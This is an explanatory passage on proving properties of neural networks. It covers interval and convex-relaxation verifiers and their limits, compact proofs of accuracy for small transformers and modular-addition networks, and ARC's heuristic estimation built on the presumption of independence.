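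Interval bounds can blow up even when the weights don't amplify errors. Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024), in *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, analysed layers that only rotate or reflect their inputs, which leaves every length unchanged. At width 256, the true worst-case growth factor for such a network is about 12.8 however many layers it has, while each layer multiplies the interval bound by about 12.8. They call this the "wrapping effect", a term from the numerical study of differential equations, where repeatedly wrapping a rotated shape in an upright box causes the same problem.

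So far the calculation does not support Hilton's argument, since everything in it can be proved with little computation. Real networks are harder because ReLUs make the network a different product of matrices for each on-off pattern, and there are too many patterns to multiply out. Layer-by-layer bounds are still feasible to compute but are very loose. For random ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 100 neurons, *Expected Tight Bounds for Robust Training* (2019) lists these bounds in tables because they were too loose to plot alongside the sampled outputs.

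The bound on vector lengths still holds, because a ReLU never moves two values further apart. This bound is much tighter than the one from intervals here, but it still doubles with every layer, so over 50 layers it would grow by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

### What tighter relaxations recover

How much of the lost information can a better relaxation keep? Theorists have answered this for several kinds of verifier.

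Intervals have the strictest limits. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that for any ReLU network that classifies three points on a line, there is a true robustness claim about these points that intervals cannot prove. Their result for networks with one hidden layer is stronger. Suppose neighboring points are 2 apart and have alternating labels, and the goal is to prove that the label stays the same within distance α of each point. With α = 0.5, intervals cannot prove this for any such network when there are nine or more points, although networks that are this robust exist.

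These results concern exact proofs. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) point out in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that, as earlier work showed, any continuous function can be approximated by a ReLU network whose interval bounds are nearly exact. But ordinary training does not generally produce such networks.

Linear relaxations such as CROWN track how each neuron depends on the input, but they enclose each ReLU separately. In the example of the neuron and its copy, this is enough when x lies between 0 and 1, where the ReLU is always on. If x can go down to −1, the best possible enclosure of a single ReLU is a triangle in which the output is at least 0, at least x and at most (x + 1)/2. At x = 0, this lets each of the two neurons take any value from 0 to 0.5, so their difference can be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5, even though the true difference is still 0.

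*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) tested how much this matters in practice by computing the best bounds that any method of this type could reach. This required solving an optimisation problem for every neuron, and the experiments took more than 22 years of processor time. The table shows results for networks that read handwritten digits and have two hidden layers of only 100 neurons each. A robust error is an image that the network mislabels, or could mislabel after a change of at most ε per pixel. The exact solver did not always finish within its limit of one hour per image, so some of its results are ranges.

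| Training | ε | Errors found by an attack | True rate, from the exact solver | Upper limit from the best relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43% to 48.67% | 65.70% |
| on adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% |
| for verifiability | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% |

For the first two networks, even the best relaxation of single neurons leaves a wide gap. A widely used version that needs less computation gave 75.85% and 71.34%, so most of the looseness comes from treating neurons separately rather than from shortcuts in the software. Salman and colleagues say one likely source is the loss of correlations between neurons in the same layer. They add that a loose bound in an early layer loosens all the later ones. Training can largely remove the problem, as the third network shows.

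Baader and colleagues prove that a similar gap exists for max(x, y), the function that returns the larger of two numbers. No relaxation that treats each neuron separately gives exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes this function. One such network computes y + ReLU(x − y). When x and y lie between 0 and 1, its largest output is 1, but the triangle relaxation gives an upper limit of 1.5.

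A relaxation can avoid this error by using more information about the neuron's inputs. Because x is at most 1, ReLU(x − y) is at most 1 − y, and adding y gives the correct limit of 1. The triangle cannot give this bound because it uses only the neuron's weighted sum x − y, not y itself. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) describes a relaxation that considers one neuron at a time and still gets past the limit found by Salman and colleagues. In its experiments, a fast verifier built on this idea did better than the best possible verifier based on triangles.

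The next step is to enclose a whole layer of neurons together. In the example of the neuron and its copy, this preserves the fact that the two are equal, so it gives the exact answer, 0. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) shows that this method is still inexact for some networks, and that the error can be arbitrarily large.

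This is because all these relaxations use convex sets, which contain the straight line between any two of their points. In one example, the first layer has two neurons that can output the pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2), but never (1, 1). Any convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains their midpoint, (1, 1). The later layers add the distances of the pair's two numbers from 1. The smallest value the network can produce is 1, but the relaxation allows 0 because it includes (1, 1).

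Enclosing several layers at once does not solve the problem in general. Mao, Zhang and Vechev prove that for any fixed share of the layers below 100%, there is some network for which a relaxation that handles that share jointly does not give exact bounds. They also prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent one for which layer-wise relaxations are exact, but their construction uses the exact bounds that the verifier is supposed to find. Finally, they prove that branch and bound needs no more cases with layer-wise relaxations than with relaxations of single neurons, and sometimes exponentially fewer, although each case takes longer to solve because relaxing a whole layer requires more computation.

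The theorems show that for some networks, every verifier that relies on a single convex relaxation fails. They do not show that this happens for typical trained networks, and branch and bound is exact given enough time. Complexity theory gives a more general limit, which holds for any method of proof. Finding a counterexample to robustness is NP-complete, so proving that none exists is coNP-hard. Unless NP and coNP are equal, which most experts doubt, some robust networks have no proof of robustness whose length is polynomial in the size of the network. The result does not show how common such networks are.

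### Why trained networks have incidental interactions

Training changes a network's weights only to reduce the average error. If an interaction between two parts of the network rarely changes an answer, removing it would barely reduce that error, so training may leave it in place.

Interpretability researchers have a more specific explanation, called superposition. They call a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curved edge or a mention of a city, a "feature". A network may need to represent many more features than it has neurons. It can do so by representing each feature as a pattern of activity across many neurons, with patterns that overlap slightly. When the network reads one feature, it also picks up a little of every other active feature. This unwanted contribution is called interference.

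Suppose a layer of 256 neurons represents 4,096 features, each as a pattern of activity, and any two patterns overlap by 1/16 with random sign, which is about typical for random directions in 256 dimensions. If a feature has strength 1 and 20 others are active at the same strength, the interference is typically √20/16 ≈ 0.3, and the network can still read the feature. In the worst case, all 20 overlaps have the same sign and the interference is 20/16 = 1.25, which is enough to hide the feature.

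The limit of 20 active features would also need a proof. It holds because a normal text or image contains only a few of the things the network can represent, which is a fact about the data and not about the weights. If a proof has to cover the case where all 4,095 other features are active at once, the interference can reach 4,095/16 ≈ 256.

Recent work suggests that individual neurons are less mixed than this picture implies. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

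Clean neurons would make it easier to say what each part of a network does, so less of the computation would end up in error terms, but the remaining terms could still add up to a lot. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, for example, 90% (3,686) might each have one main job and a side effect 1% as strong. Together, the side effects would come to about 0.6 times the strength of one main effect if they were unrelated, but about 37 times if they all lined up. A worst-case proof would also have to cover the rare inputs on which a neuron contributes two concepts at once. Clean neurons would help an average-case claim more, because a rare effect of limited size has little influence on an average.

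A proof must account for the connections as well as the neurons. In the four-layer example, the interval bound depends only on the sizes of the weights, so it grows to 65,536 whether or not each neuron has a clear meaning.

Training a network to be verifiable changes its weights. Mao, Müller and colleagues show that interval bounds are exact for a two-layer network without ReLUs only if all the paths from a given input to a given output, one through each hidden neuron, have effects of the same sign. The effects then don't cancel, so taking absolute values before adding them doesn't loosen the bounds. In a network with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, the combined matrix has 65,536 entries, but if none of the weights is zero, the designer can freely choose the signs of only 511 of them. In their experiments, training on interval bounds brought ReLU networks close to this condition but reduced their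 accuracy. Training methods that don't use interval bounds hardly moved the networks towards it.

These results qualify Hilton's argument. A developer can remove many incidental interactions, but doing so also removes combinations of positive and negative effects that the network could have used.

### Can a lack of structure be proved?

Hilton's argument also rests on the more general claim that it is hard to prove a lack of structure. To prove that 400 small contributions do not line up, an analyst has to rule out every pattern that could make them line up. ARC listed several cases outside machine learning where a simple probabilistic argument gives a convincing answer but experts in 2024 considered a proof out of reach.

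One example is the normality of π, which includes the claim that each digit from 0 to 9 makes up a tenth of π's decimal expansion in the long run. Random digits would do the same, and nobody had pointed out a reason for π to behave differently.

The Collatz conjecture is another example. Start with any positive whole number, halve it if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add one. The conjecture states that repeating this always leads to 1. Tripling an odd number and adding one gives an even number. If the results behave like random even numbers, two halvings follow on average, so the number shrinks to about 3/4 of its size each round. This makes it plausible that every sequence eventually comes down, but it does not rule out a starting number whose sequence never does. For some natural generalisations of the problem, mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can decide every case.

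Cryptographic hash functions are a third example. They scramble an input into a fixed number of bits that look random, and designers want it to be infeasible to find an input that gives a chosen output. A proof that no efficient algorithm can do this, for a whole family of such functions, would also prove that P ≠ NP.

A later essay from ARC, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, gives an example that mathematicians have since largely settled. The Liouville function λ(n) is 1 if n has an even number of prime factors, counting repeated ones, and −1 if it has an odd number. Since 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors, λ(12) = −1. The problem is to find the average of λ(n) over all numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. If the values behave like independent coin flips, their sum will typically be around √(2³⁰) = 32,768, so the average will be about 0.00003. With no cancellation, the sum could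 be as large as 2³⁰.

When ARC published the essay, mathematicians could prove that the average tends to zero, but not that the values cancel as well as coin flips do. The essay notes that the Riemann hypothesis would imply this stronger cancellation. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that, for every ε > 0, the sum of λ(n) up to N grows no faster than a constant times N^(1/2 + ε).

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) reports that Alpöge works at Anthropic and produced the proof with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later, after several independent checking programs had accepted it. Two of these programs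 come with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. Neural network verifiers do not yet have this level of assurance.

It is therefore possible to prove that something behaves almost randomly, even in a case that mathematicians had failed to prove for 167 years. The proof's Lean code has 17 million lines, and Alpöge's attempt to turn it into human-readable text passed 250,000 pages, as Romero reports. The coin-flip argument gives the same rate of cancellation in a few lines, but without certainty.

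The coin-flip argument is also wrong in its details, because the values of λ are not independent. Doubling a number adds one prime factor, so λ(2n) is always −λ(n). The estimate of the sum still holds because this relation does not give too many of the values the same sign. Other relations could have done that, and only the proof rules them all out.

The proof weakens one reason for pessimism about proofs for neural networks. AI systems can now produce proofs far longer than any person could, whereas in 2024 it was natural to assume that people had to find and write them. But λ can be defined in one sentence and has a rich theory behind it, while a trained network has millions or billions of weights and no such theory. Better provers also cannot find short proofs that do not exist, so the result from complexity theory still applies.

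Hash functions are the closest of ARC's examples to a neural network, since a network of ReLUs can compute one exactly. A network could take 256 bits, compute a 256-bit hash, and raise an alarm only if the result equals one particular value. If the hash behaves like a random function, the alarm goes off on about 2⁻²⁵⁶, or 10⁻⁷⁷, of all inputs. It is hard to see what could make this average-case estimate badly wrong apart from undiscovered structure in the hash. The worst-case claim, that no input raises the alarm, is much less certain, because a random function has a 63% chance of producing the alarm value on at least one of the 2²⁵⁶ inputs.

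## Can understanding a network make its proof shorter?

An analyst who understands more of a network leaves less of it in error terms, so understanding should allow shorter proofs or tighter bounds. Gross and colleagues tested this in a study that ARC funded. They looked for compact proofs, which are proofs about a particular network that are much shorter than checking every input. They devised 102 proof strategies and applied them to 151 small networks that output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63.

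### How the networks find the largest number

The networks are one-layer transformers with one attention head and no ReLU neurons. Each was trained on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of all possible sequences.

A network first converts each of the four numbers into a vector with 32 entries. The attention head then gives each position a score and turns the four scores into weights that add up to 1, with each weight proportional to e raised to the power of its score. The head uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of information from the four positions. The last step converts this sum into 64 output scores, one for each possible answer, and the network's answer is the one with the highest score.

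The computation splits into three paths:

- The QK path (for "query" and "key") sets the attention scores, which can depend on the last number in the sequence and on the number that receives the attention.
- The OV path (for "output" and "value") determines how a number that receives attention changes the 64 output scores.
- The direct path carries the last number to the output without going through the attention head.

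Apart from small effects of position, a table with 64 rows and 64 columns describes each path completely. Gross and colleagues found a simple algorithm in these tables. The attention score rises by about 1.24 for each increase of 1 in a number, almost regardless of the last number in the sequence. Since e^1.24 is about 3.4, the head gives each number roughly 3.4 times the weight of a number 1 smaller. In the sequence 10, 50, 49, 20, the 50 gets about 77% of the weight and the 49 about 23%. The OV path then copies inputs above about 6, raising the output score of the same number more than any other. Copying is unreliable for smaller inputs, but this matters only when all four numbers are small, which happens in about 0.01% of sequences.

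### Turning an explanation into a proof

Interpretability researchers usually test an explanation like this by ablation. They replace the parts the explanation ignores with zeros or averages and check whether the network still works. For example, removing the effect of position on attention changed average accuracy only from 0.9992 to 0.9993. This is good evidence that position doesn't matter much, but not a proof about the original network.

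The proofs instead use pessimal ablation, which sets each unexplained part to its most harmful value. If the network still gives the right answer with these values, it must also do so with the real ones.

Each proof consists of a program and a theorem. The program calculates a number from a network's weights. The theorem, which people prove by hand, states that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The length of the proof is roughly the number of operations the program performs. It does not include the work of finding the proof, as Jason Gross, who led the study, explains in *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025), an episode of the podcast AXRP. A researcher can therefore spend months studying a network and still end up with a short proof.

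Even someone who understands nothing about a network can shorten a proof by accepting a looser bound. Running the network on half of all sequences and getting only right answers proves an accuracy of at least 50%, with half the computation of running it on all of them. An explanation has to offer a better tradeoff between length and tightness than this. Gross told Filan that proofs are a good target for AI systems that search for explanations, because a short proof with a tight bound is hard to get by cheating.

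### From 140 trillion operations to two million

The table shows the average results for the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic without the mean-plus-difference trick | 2²¹ | 0.349 |
| Sub-cubic with an approximate direct path | 2²¹ | 0.633 |
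| Sub-cubic with an approximate direct path and a cruder error bound | 2²¹ | 0.0000034 |

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences.

The cubic proof relies on the attention head computing a weighted average. In the sequence 20, 50, 30, 10, the largest number is 50 and the last is 10. The combined effect of the 20 and the 30 lies between the effects of two 20s and two 30s. Gross and colleagues prove that the network gets this sequence right if it gets a set of simpler ones right, such as 20, 50, 20, 10 and 30, 50, 30, 10. These simpler sequences contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The program therefore checks combinations of three numbers instead of four, and assumes the worst possible order for each. The computation required grows with the cube of how many different numbers can appear in a sequence, which is why the proof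 is called cubic.

This reduces the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the proved accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. The reduction is even larger for longer sequences. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes and proves an average accuracy of 88.4%.

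Sub-cubic proofs can consider only two numbers at a time, so they must use more of the algorithm. Because attention rises so steeply, it hardly matters which small numbers accompany a much larger one. The program therefore chooses a gap, usually between 1 and 5. It handles together all sequences whose other numbers are at least that far below the largest, and assumes that these numbers affect the output as harmfully as possible. It counts sequences with closer numbers as failures. For the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, these make up about 6.9% of all sequences.

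### The mean-plus-difference trick

The rest of the loss comes mainly from adding up worst cases that cannot occur together. Suppose a program needs the smallest value of f(x, y) + g(y, z), but can look at only two of the three variables at a time. Let the functions have these values:

| | y = 0 | y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| f, depending on x | 0 or 1 | 10 or 11 |
| g, depending on z | 0 or 1 | −10 or −9 |

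The smallest possible sum is 0, for either value of y. If the program minimises f and g separately, it gets 0 for f and −10 for g, so its lower limit is −10. That limit combines f at y = 0 with g at y = 1. Interval bounds lose information in the same way when they subtract a neuron from its own copy.

We can move the average of f over x into g. This average is 0.5 for y = 0 and 10.5 for y = 1. Adding it to g gives 0.5 or 1.5 for both values of y, so the minimum is 0.5. Subtracting it from f leaves −0.5 or 0.5, so the minimum is −0.5. The two minima add up to 0, which is the exact answer.

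With 64 values for each variable, the program checks about 8,000 table entries instead of 262,000 combinations. The limit is always valid, but it is tight only if f depends much more on y than on x. An analyst who understands the network knows where this holds. The trick raises the accuracy that the sub-cubic proof can certify from 0.349 to 0.702.

Tight error bounds matter even more when a proof approximates the direct path. Gross and colleagues developed a way to bound the differences between entries in a row of a matrix product without computing the product. They used this method to prove an average accuracy of 0.633, whereas the proof with a simpler error bound certified only about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences.

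### Measuring how much a proof explains

Gross and colleagues measure the understanding in a proof by its unexplained dimensionality. This is how many numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour, assuming the explanation has the right structure. The brute-force proof treats the network as a black box with 64 output scores for each of 64⁴ sequences, so its unexplained dimensionality is 64⁵ = 2³⁰, or about a billion. The figure is about 2¹⁴ for the cubic proof, mostly from the entries of the three tables, and between 2¹² and 2¹³ for the sub-cubic proofs.

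Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. Gross and colleagues found it hard to shorten the part of the proof that covers the OV path, which was also the path they understood least. They knew that it copies numbers but not how its weights do so, and they had to multiply out its matrices. They also learned from working on the proofs that the direct path's effect must be nearly the same whatever the last number is, because they could replace that effect with its average over all last numbers without loosening the bound much.

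Unexplained dimensionality measures how much of the network a proof's explanation covers, but not how accurate the explanation is. They tested accuracy with the QK table. If attention depended only on the size of the number receiving it, every row of this table would be the same. The table would then have rank one, which means that all its rows are multiples of a single row. Any table can be written as a sum of rank-one pieces, and its singular values measure how strong the pieces are. The first singular value averages about 7,800 and the second about 13, so a single piece describes the table very well.

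The ratio between the two values varies across networks, so the rank-one description is more accurate for some than for others. Networks with a higher ratio tended to get tighter bounds from proofs of the same type and length. For one type of proof, the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds. But the effect is modest, since a ratio one standard deviation higher goes with a bound only about 0.026 higher.

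The relationship reverses across different types of proof, and the types that use more understanding give looser bounds. Understanding lets a proof leave out details, but the proof then has to assume the worst case for each of them. To avoid this loosening, ARC has produced a heuristic estimate for the same kind of network, approximating the error terms instead of bounding them.

### Errors without structure

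The clearest measurement of this problem comes from the QK table. The network stores the table as a product of four matrices, two from the vectors for the 64 numbers and two from the attention head. Multiplying them takes more operations than the shortest proofs allow, so these proofs approximate each matrix separately.

Gross and colleagues removed the strongest one or two rank-one pieces from each matrix and calculated their effects exactly. The remaining error is a product of four matrices that look like random noise. The proof must then limit how much two entries in the same row of this product can differ, because such a difference could make the head attend more to a smaller number than to a larger one. The table gives several limits on this difference for the network they studied most closely. The last column compares each limit with the increase in attention when a number goes up by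 1, which is about 7 on this scale.

| How the error is bounded | Largest difference | Equivalent gap between numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices (exact) | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply out some of them, then limit row differences | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four matrices | 43 | 6 |
| Limit row differences one matrix at a time | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the four matrices | 2,732 | 390 |

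With a limit of 97, the proof can guarantee that the head attends more to the larger of two numbers only if they are at least 14 apart. The largest number is ahead of all the others by 15 or more in just 36% of sequences, which fits the accuracy of only about 0.3 that proofs with this limit certify. A limit of 2,732 is useless, because two numbers can never be more than 63 apart. The study's main text describes the result of approximating the matrices separately as "a trivial bound on performance", but its appendix shows that whether the bound is trivial depends on how the proof combines the errors.

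The real errors behave much like unrelated ones. The size of a matrix here is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The four error matrices have sizes of about 10, 4, 4 and 10, and the unrounded sizes multiply to 1,932. Multiplying the matrices involves three rounds of adding up 32 terms. If the terms were unrelated, each round would make the typical size √32 times smaller than in the worst case, so the product would have a size of about 1,932/(√32)³ ≈ 11. Its actual size is about 12.

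Nobody knows a short proof that the errors are this small. For this network, multiplying out the matrices proves it, and this takes little compute because the matrices are tiny. In a deeper network, non-linear functions separate most of the matrices, so an analyst can't simply multiply them. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors don't build up from layer to layer.

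### Modular addition and ReLU neurons

The networks in this study had no ReLU neurons, which most networks depend on. In a transformer, each layer usually has a separate part, called the MLP, made of these or similar non-linear neurons. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, looked for a compact proof about an MLP. They point out that k matrices of size m by m can't be combined into one matrix when there are ReLUs between them, so a description needs all km² entries instead of m².

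Their networks add two numbers from 0 to 58 and subtract 59 if the sum is 59 or more, so 40 + 30 gives 11. Attention is fixed, so an MLP with 512 ReLU neurons does most of the computation. Earlier research had found that such networks represent a number a as a point on a circle at angle ka, for a few values of k called frequencies. Averaging the points for a and b gives a point in the direction k(a + b)/2, or the opposite direction, and the MLP then doubles this angle. But researchers had established the doubling only by running the MLP on every input.

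Yip and colleagues worked out how the neurons do it. Each neuron responds most strongly to inputs in a particular direction, given by an angle φ, and changes the score of each answer c by an amount proportional to cos(kc + 2φ). If infinitely many neurons covered all directions evenly, their total effect on the score of c would be proportional to

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

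where φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. The real neurons approximate this integral with rectangles, as in an introductory calculus course. A neuron's weights set the width of its rectangle, and its activation determines the height.

The explanation leads to a short proof. Yip and colleagues handle a linear part of the ReLU separately and show that, without it, the slope of the curve under the integral is never more than 2. Within each rectangle, the curve can therefore differ from the rectangle's height by at most twice the distance from the neuron's angle. Adding up these errors, plus a small allowance for angles that don't match exactly, gives a limit on the total error that holds for every a, b and c. The program never runs the MLP on an input, and its number of operations grows only in proportion to the number of neurons.

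| Frequency | Actual error | Proved limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5% | 70% |
| 18 | 3% | 49% |
| 21 | 5% | 54% |
| 22 | 3% | 48% |

The limits are informative because they are below 100%, but they are 11 to 16 times the actual error. One reason is that they don't account for how errors from overlapping rectangles partly cancel errors from gaps between rectangles. Yip and colleagues could not find a computationally efficient way to account for this.

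They trained 151 networks. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output, as the explanation requires. These 100 networks used 358 frequencies in total, and the actual error was below 10% for 295 of those frequencies. For these 295, the median proved limit on the error was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive bound.

These limits cover only each neuron's response at its main frequency, so none of them bounds the network's accuracy. That response almost vanishes when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, but a weaker response at twice the main frequency then helps the network find the right answer.

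### Using proofs to compare explanations

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) did prove bounds on the accuracy of networks with ReLU neurons. The researchers trained 100 networks with one hidden layer. Each network receives two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and outputs the single rearrangement that has the same effect as applying both in turn.

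Wu and colleagues found structure in such networks that two earlier teams, who had published different explanations, had both missed. The weights represent each rearrangement by the way it permutes a small set of points, such as five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. In an idealised network that follows this pattern exactly, symmetry makes the margin of the correct answer the same for all 14,400 input pairs, so a program can find it with a single run. For each pair, the program then calculates an upper limit on the difference between the real and the idealised network. If the margin exceeds this limit, the real network's answer must be correct.

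The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.20 seconds for brute force. The average proved accuracy was 50.4%, but about half the networks had bounds close to 100% and the rest had bounds of 0%. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45% deviated from the explanation, for example because some of the necessary neurons were missing. For the other 55%, the average bound was 91.7%.

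They also tried to build a proof from one of the earlier explanations, that each neuron responds identically to certain groups of rearrangements. This proof gave a bound of 0% for every network. The observation about the neurons was correct, but it left too many weights unspecified, and the proof had to cover the worst case for those weights.

The earlier team had supported this explanation with experiments that intervened on the neurons. Wu and colleagues repeated these experiments on a network for which the explanation could not be true, and the results still seemed to support it. A tight bound is therefore stronger evidence for an explanation than such experiments. A bound of 0% is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the explanation may be correct but poorly translated into a proof.

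Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use this case to argue that interpretability needs better criteria for choosing between explanations. They compare compact proofs with three common interpretability methods and consider the proofs promising because they reward accuracy and simplicity together.

### What stands in the way of larger networks

Gross told Filan that random-looking noise is the biggest obstacle to proofs about larger networks. Some of it comes from weights that do nothing useful, and further training could suppress it. Gross was advising projects that tried this, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi list a forthcoming paper by Jaburi, Mehta, Noubir and Gross, *Fine-tuning neural networks to match their interpretation*. Training on interval bounds also makes networks easier to verify but reduces their accuracy, so fine-tuning could reduce it too.

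Other noise, such as the interference between features in superposition, is a side effect of computations that the network needs, so removing it would damage the network. The overlaps between random patterns are almost always small, but proving this for a particular set means checking every pair, and a layer with 4,096 features has about 8.4 million pairs. Gross suggests rearranging networks so that their patterns follow a system. A single general argument could then limit all the overlaps.

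Another option is to choose a claim that tolerates some errors. In *Noise-Tolerant Verification of Compositional Boolean Recovery*, Jha gives an example with parity, the rule for whether the number of ones in the input is odd. A network can differ from parity on only a few hundred inputs, yet an exact formula for what it computes has 24,998 terms. A test that requires the exact formula would reject the network even though it has essentially learned the rule. Jha instead uses a method from error-correcting codes to certify that the network is close enough to one simple rule to exclude all others of the same complexity.

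Gross also described a way to automate proofs for deeper networks with a crosscoder, a small network that describes the activations of all layers at once as a combination of a few features. The proof would include this description for every input in the dataset, and a program could calculate the expected accuracy from the descriptions without running the whole network. But the program would also have to bound the difference between each description and the actual input, and how much this difference could grow through the layers. This requires the same kind of error propagation that makes ordinary verifiers' bounds loose. The proof must also bound how much features interact beyond adding up, because otherwise it would have to follow every input through the network separately.

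Gross was more hopeful about proofs than ARC was. He told Filan in 2025 that none of these problems had yet looked like a fundamental obstacle. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, nobody knew in 2025 how to get informative bounds from compact proofs for much larger models.

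## What does a heuristic estimate assume instead of proving?

Compact proofs assume the worst about every part of a network that they leave unexplained. A heuristic estimate instead assumes that quantities are unrelated until someone points out a relation between them. For the four error matrices in the network that finds the largest of four numbers, this assumption gives nearly the right size. But the estimate has no guarantee, and an unnoticed relation could make it badly wrong.

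### The presumption of independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, set out this way of reasoning for ARC. Suppose we can estimate the averages of X and Y but know nothing about how the two are related. The default guess for the average of their product is then

E[XY] = E[X] · E[Y],

where E[X] is the average, or expected value, of X. For two events, this means multiplying their probabilities. Without further information, we have no more reason to expect a positive relation than a negative one. Mathematicians have long argued this way, and Terence Tao described the rule explicitly in 2012.

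Their main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both are true with probability about 1/(ln x)². Adding this up over all x up to 100 million gives an estimate of about 333,500 pairs.

The two events are related. Every prime above 2 is odd, so if x is prime, x + 2 is odd too, which makes it twice as likely to be prime. Divisibility by 3 has the opposite effect. If the events were unrelated, the probability that neither number is a multiple of 3 would be 2/3 · 2/3 = 4/9, but it is only 1/3, so the estimate must be multiplied by 3/4. The corrections for 5, 7, 11 and so on get smaller and smaller. Together, all the corrections multiply the first estimate by about 1.32, raising it to 440,368. The true number of pairs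 is 440,312.

The same thing happens in a Boolean circuit, a network of gates that each turn zeros and ones into a single zero or one. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Let x, y and z be independent coin flips. One gate computes x AND y, another computes y AND z, and a third AND gate takes those two outputs as its inputs. The first two gates each output 1 with probability 1/4, so multiplying these probabilities gives an estimate of 1/16 for the third gate outputting 1.

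Then someone points out that both gates take y as an input. If y is 0, both output 0. If y is 1, the gates pass on x and z, which are unrelated, so both outputs are 1 with probability 1/4. Since y is 1 with probability 1/2, the revised estimate is 1/2 · 1/4 = 1/8. This is exact, because only one of the eight possible inputs makes the last gate output 1. The revision still multiplies probabilities, but only after fixing the value of y, which made the two gates' outputs related.

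A shared input can also make the first guess too high. In the circuit that Christiano and colleagues work through, two AND gates with a common input feed a gate that outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. Multiplying probabilities as if the AND gates were independent gives 30/64, or about 0.47. The true probability is 0.25, because the common input makes the AND gates agree more often than independent gates would.

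### Conclusions that can be overturned

Reasoning is defeasible if new information can overturn a conclusion that was reasonable before. For example, the first estimate for the number of prime pairs x and x + 1 is the same as for twin primes, about 333,500 pairs up to 100 million. It also implies, with probability 1, that there are infinitely many such pairs. But one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, and 2 is the only even prime, so the only such pair is 2 and 3.

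A heuristic estimate can assign a statement probability 1 and still be wrong, because that probability measures only one kind of uncertainty, which Christiano and colleagues call "chance". For example, they expect about one pair of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100, but finding none or two would not be surprising. The calculated probability leaves out the other kind of uncertainty, which is the possibility that there is a relation no one has noticed.

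The relation that a heuristic estimate leaves out may be hard to find. The equation a³ + b³ = c³ has no solutions in positive whole numbers, but an estimate that treats cubes and sums of two cubes as unrelated predicts that a solution almost certainly exists, although solutions should be very rare. An algebraic identity turns any solution into a larger one, and a much more careful analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. Since there are no small solutions, there are none at all. The same kind of estimate was more accurate than Euler about a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴. Euler conjectured in 1769 that this equation has no solutions, while the heuristic predicts infinitely many, spread very thinly. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988, and in the smallest solution d is 422,481.

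A proof checker accepts a proof, accepts a disproof or stays agnostic, and one valid proof settles the question permanently. A heuristic estimator, as Christiano and colleagues define it, is a program that takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it, and always returns a best guess. It needs a set because each argument covers only some of the relevant considerations. If Alice gives a reason to think a quantity is large and Bob gives a reason to think it is small, the estimator has to combine them.

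Adding a valid argument can make a heuristic estimate worse, which never happens to a proved bound. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and nothing else is known about them. The best guess for their sum is 0. If someone then proves that A = 1, the guess rises to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, so the new guess is further off than the old one. Someone can deliberately skew the estimate this way by presenting only the positive terms or only the negative ones. Christiano and colleagues show that letting two opponents argue does not reliably fix this, because arguments for one side may be more efficient than arguments for the other.

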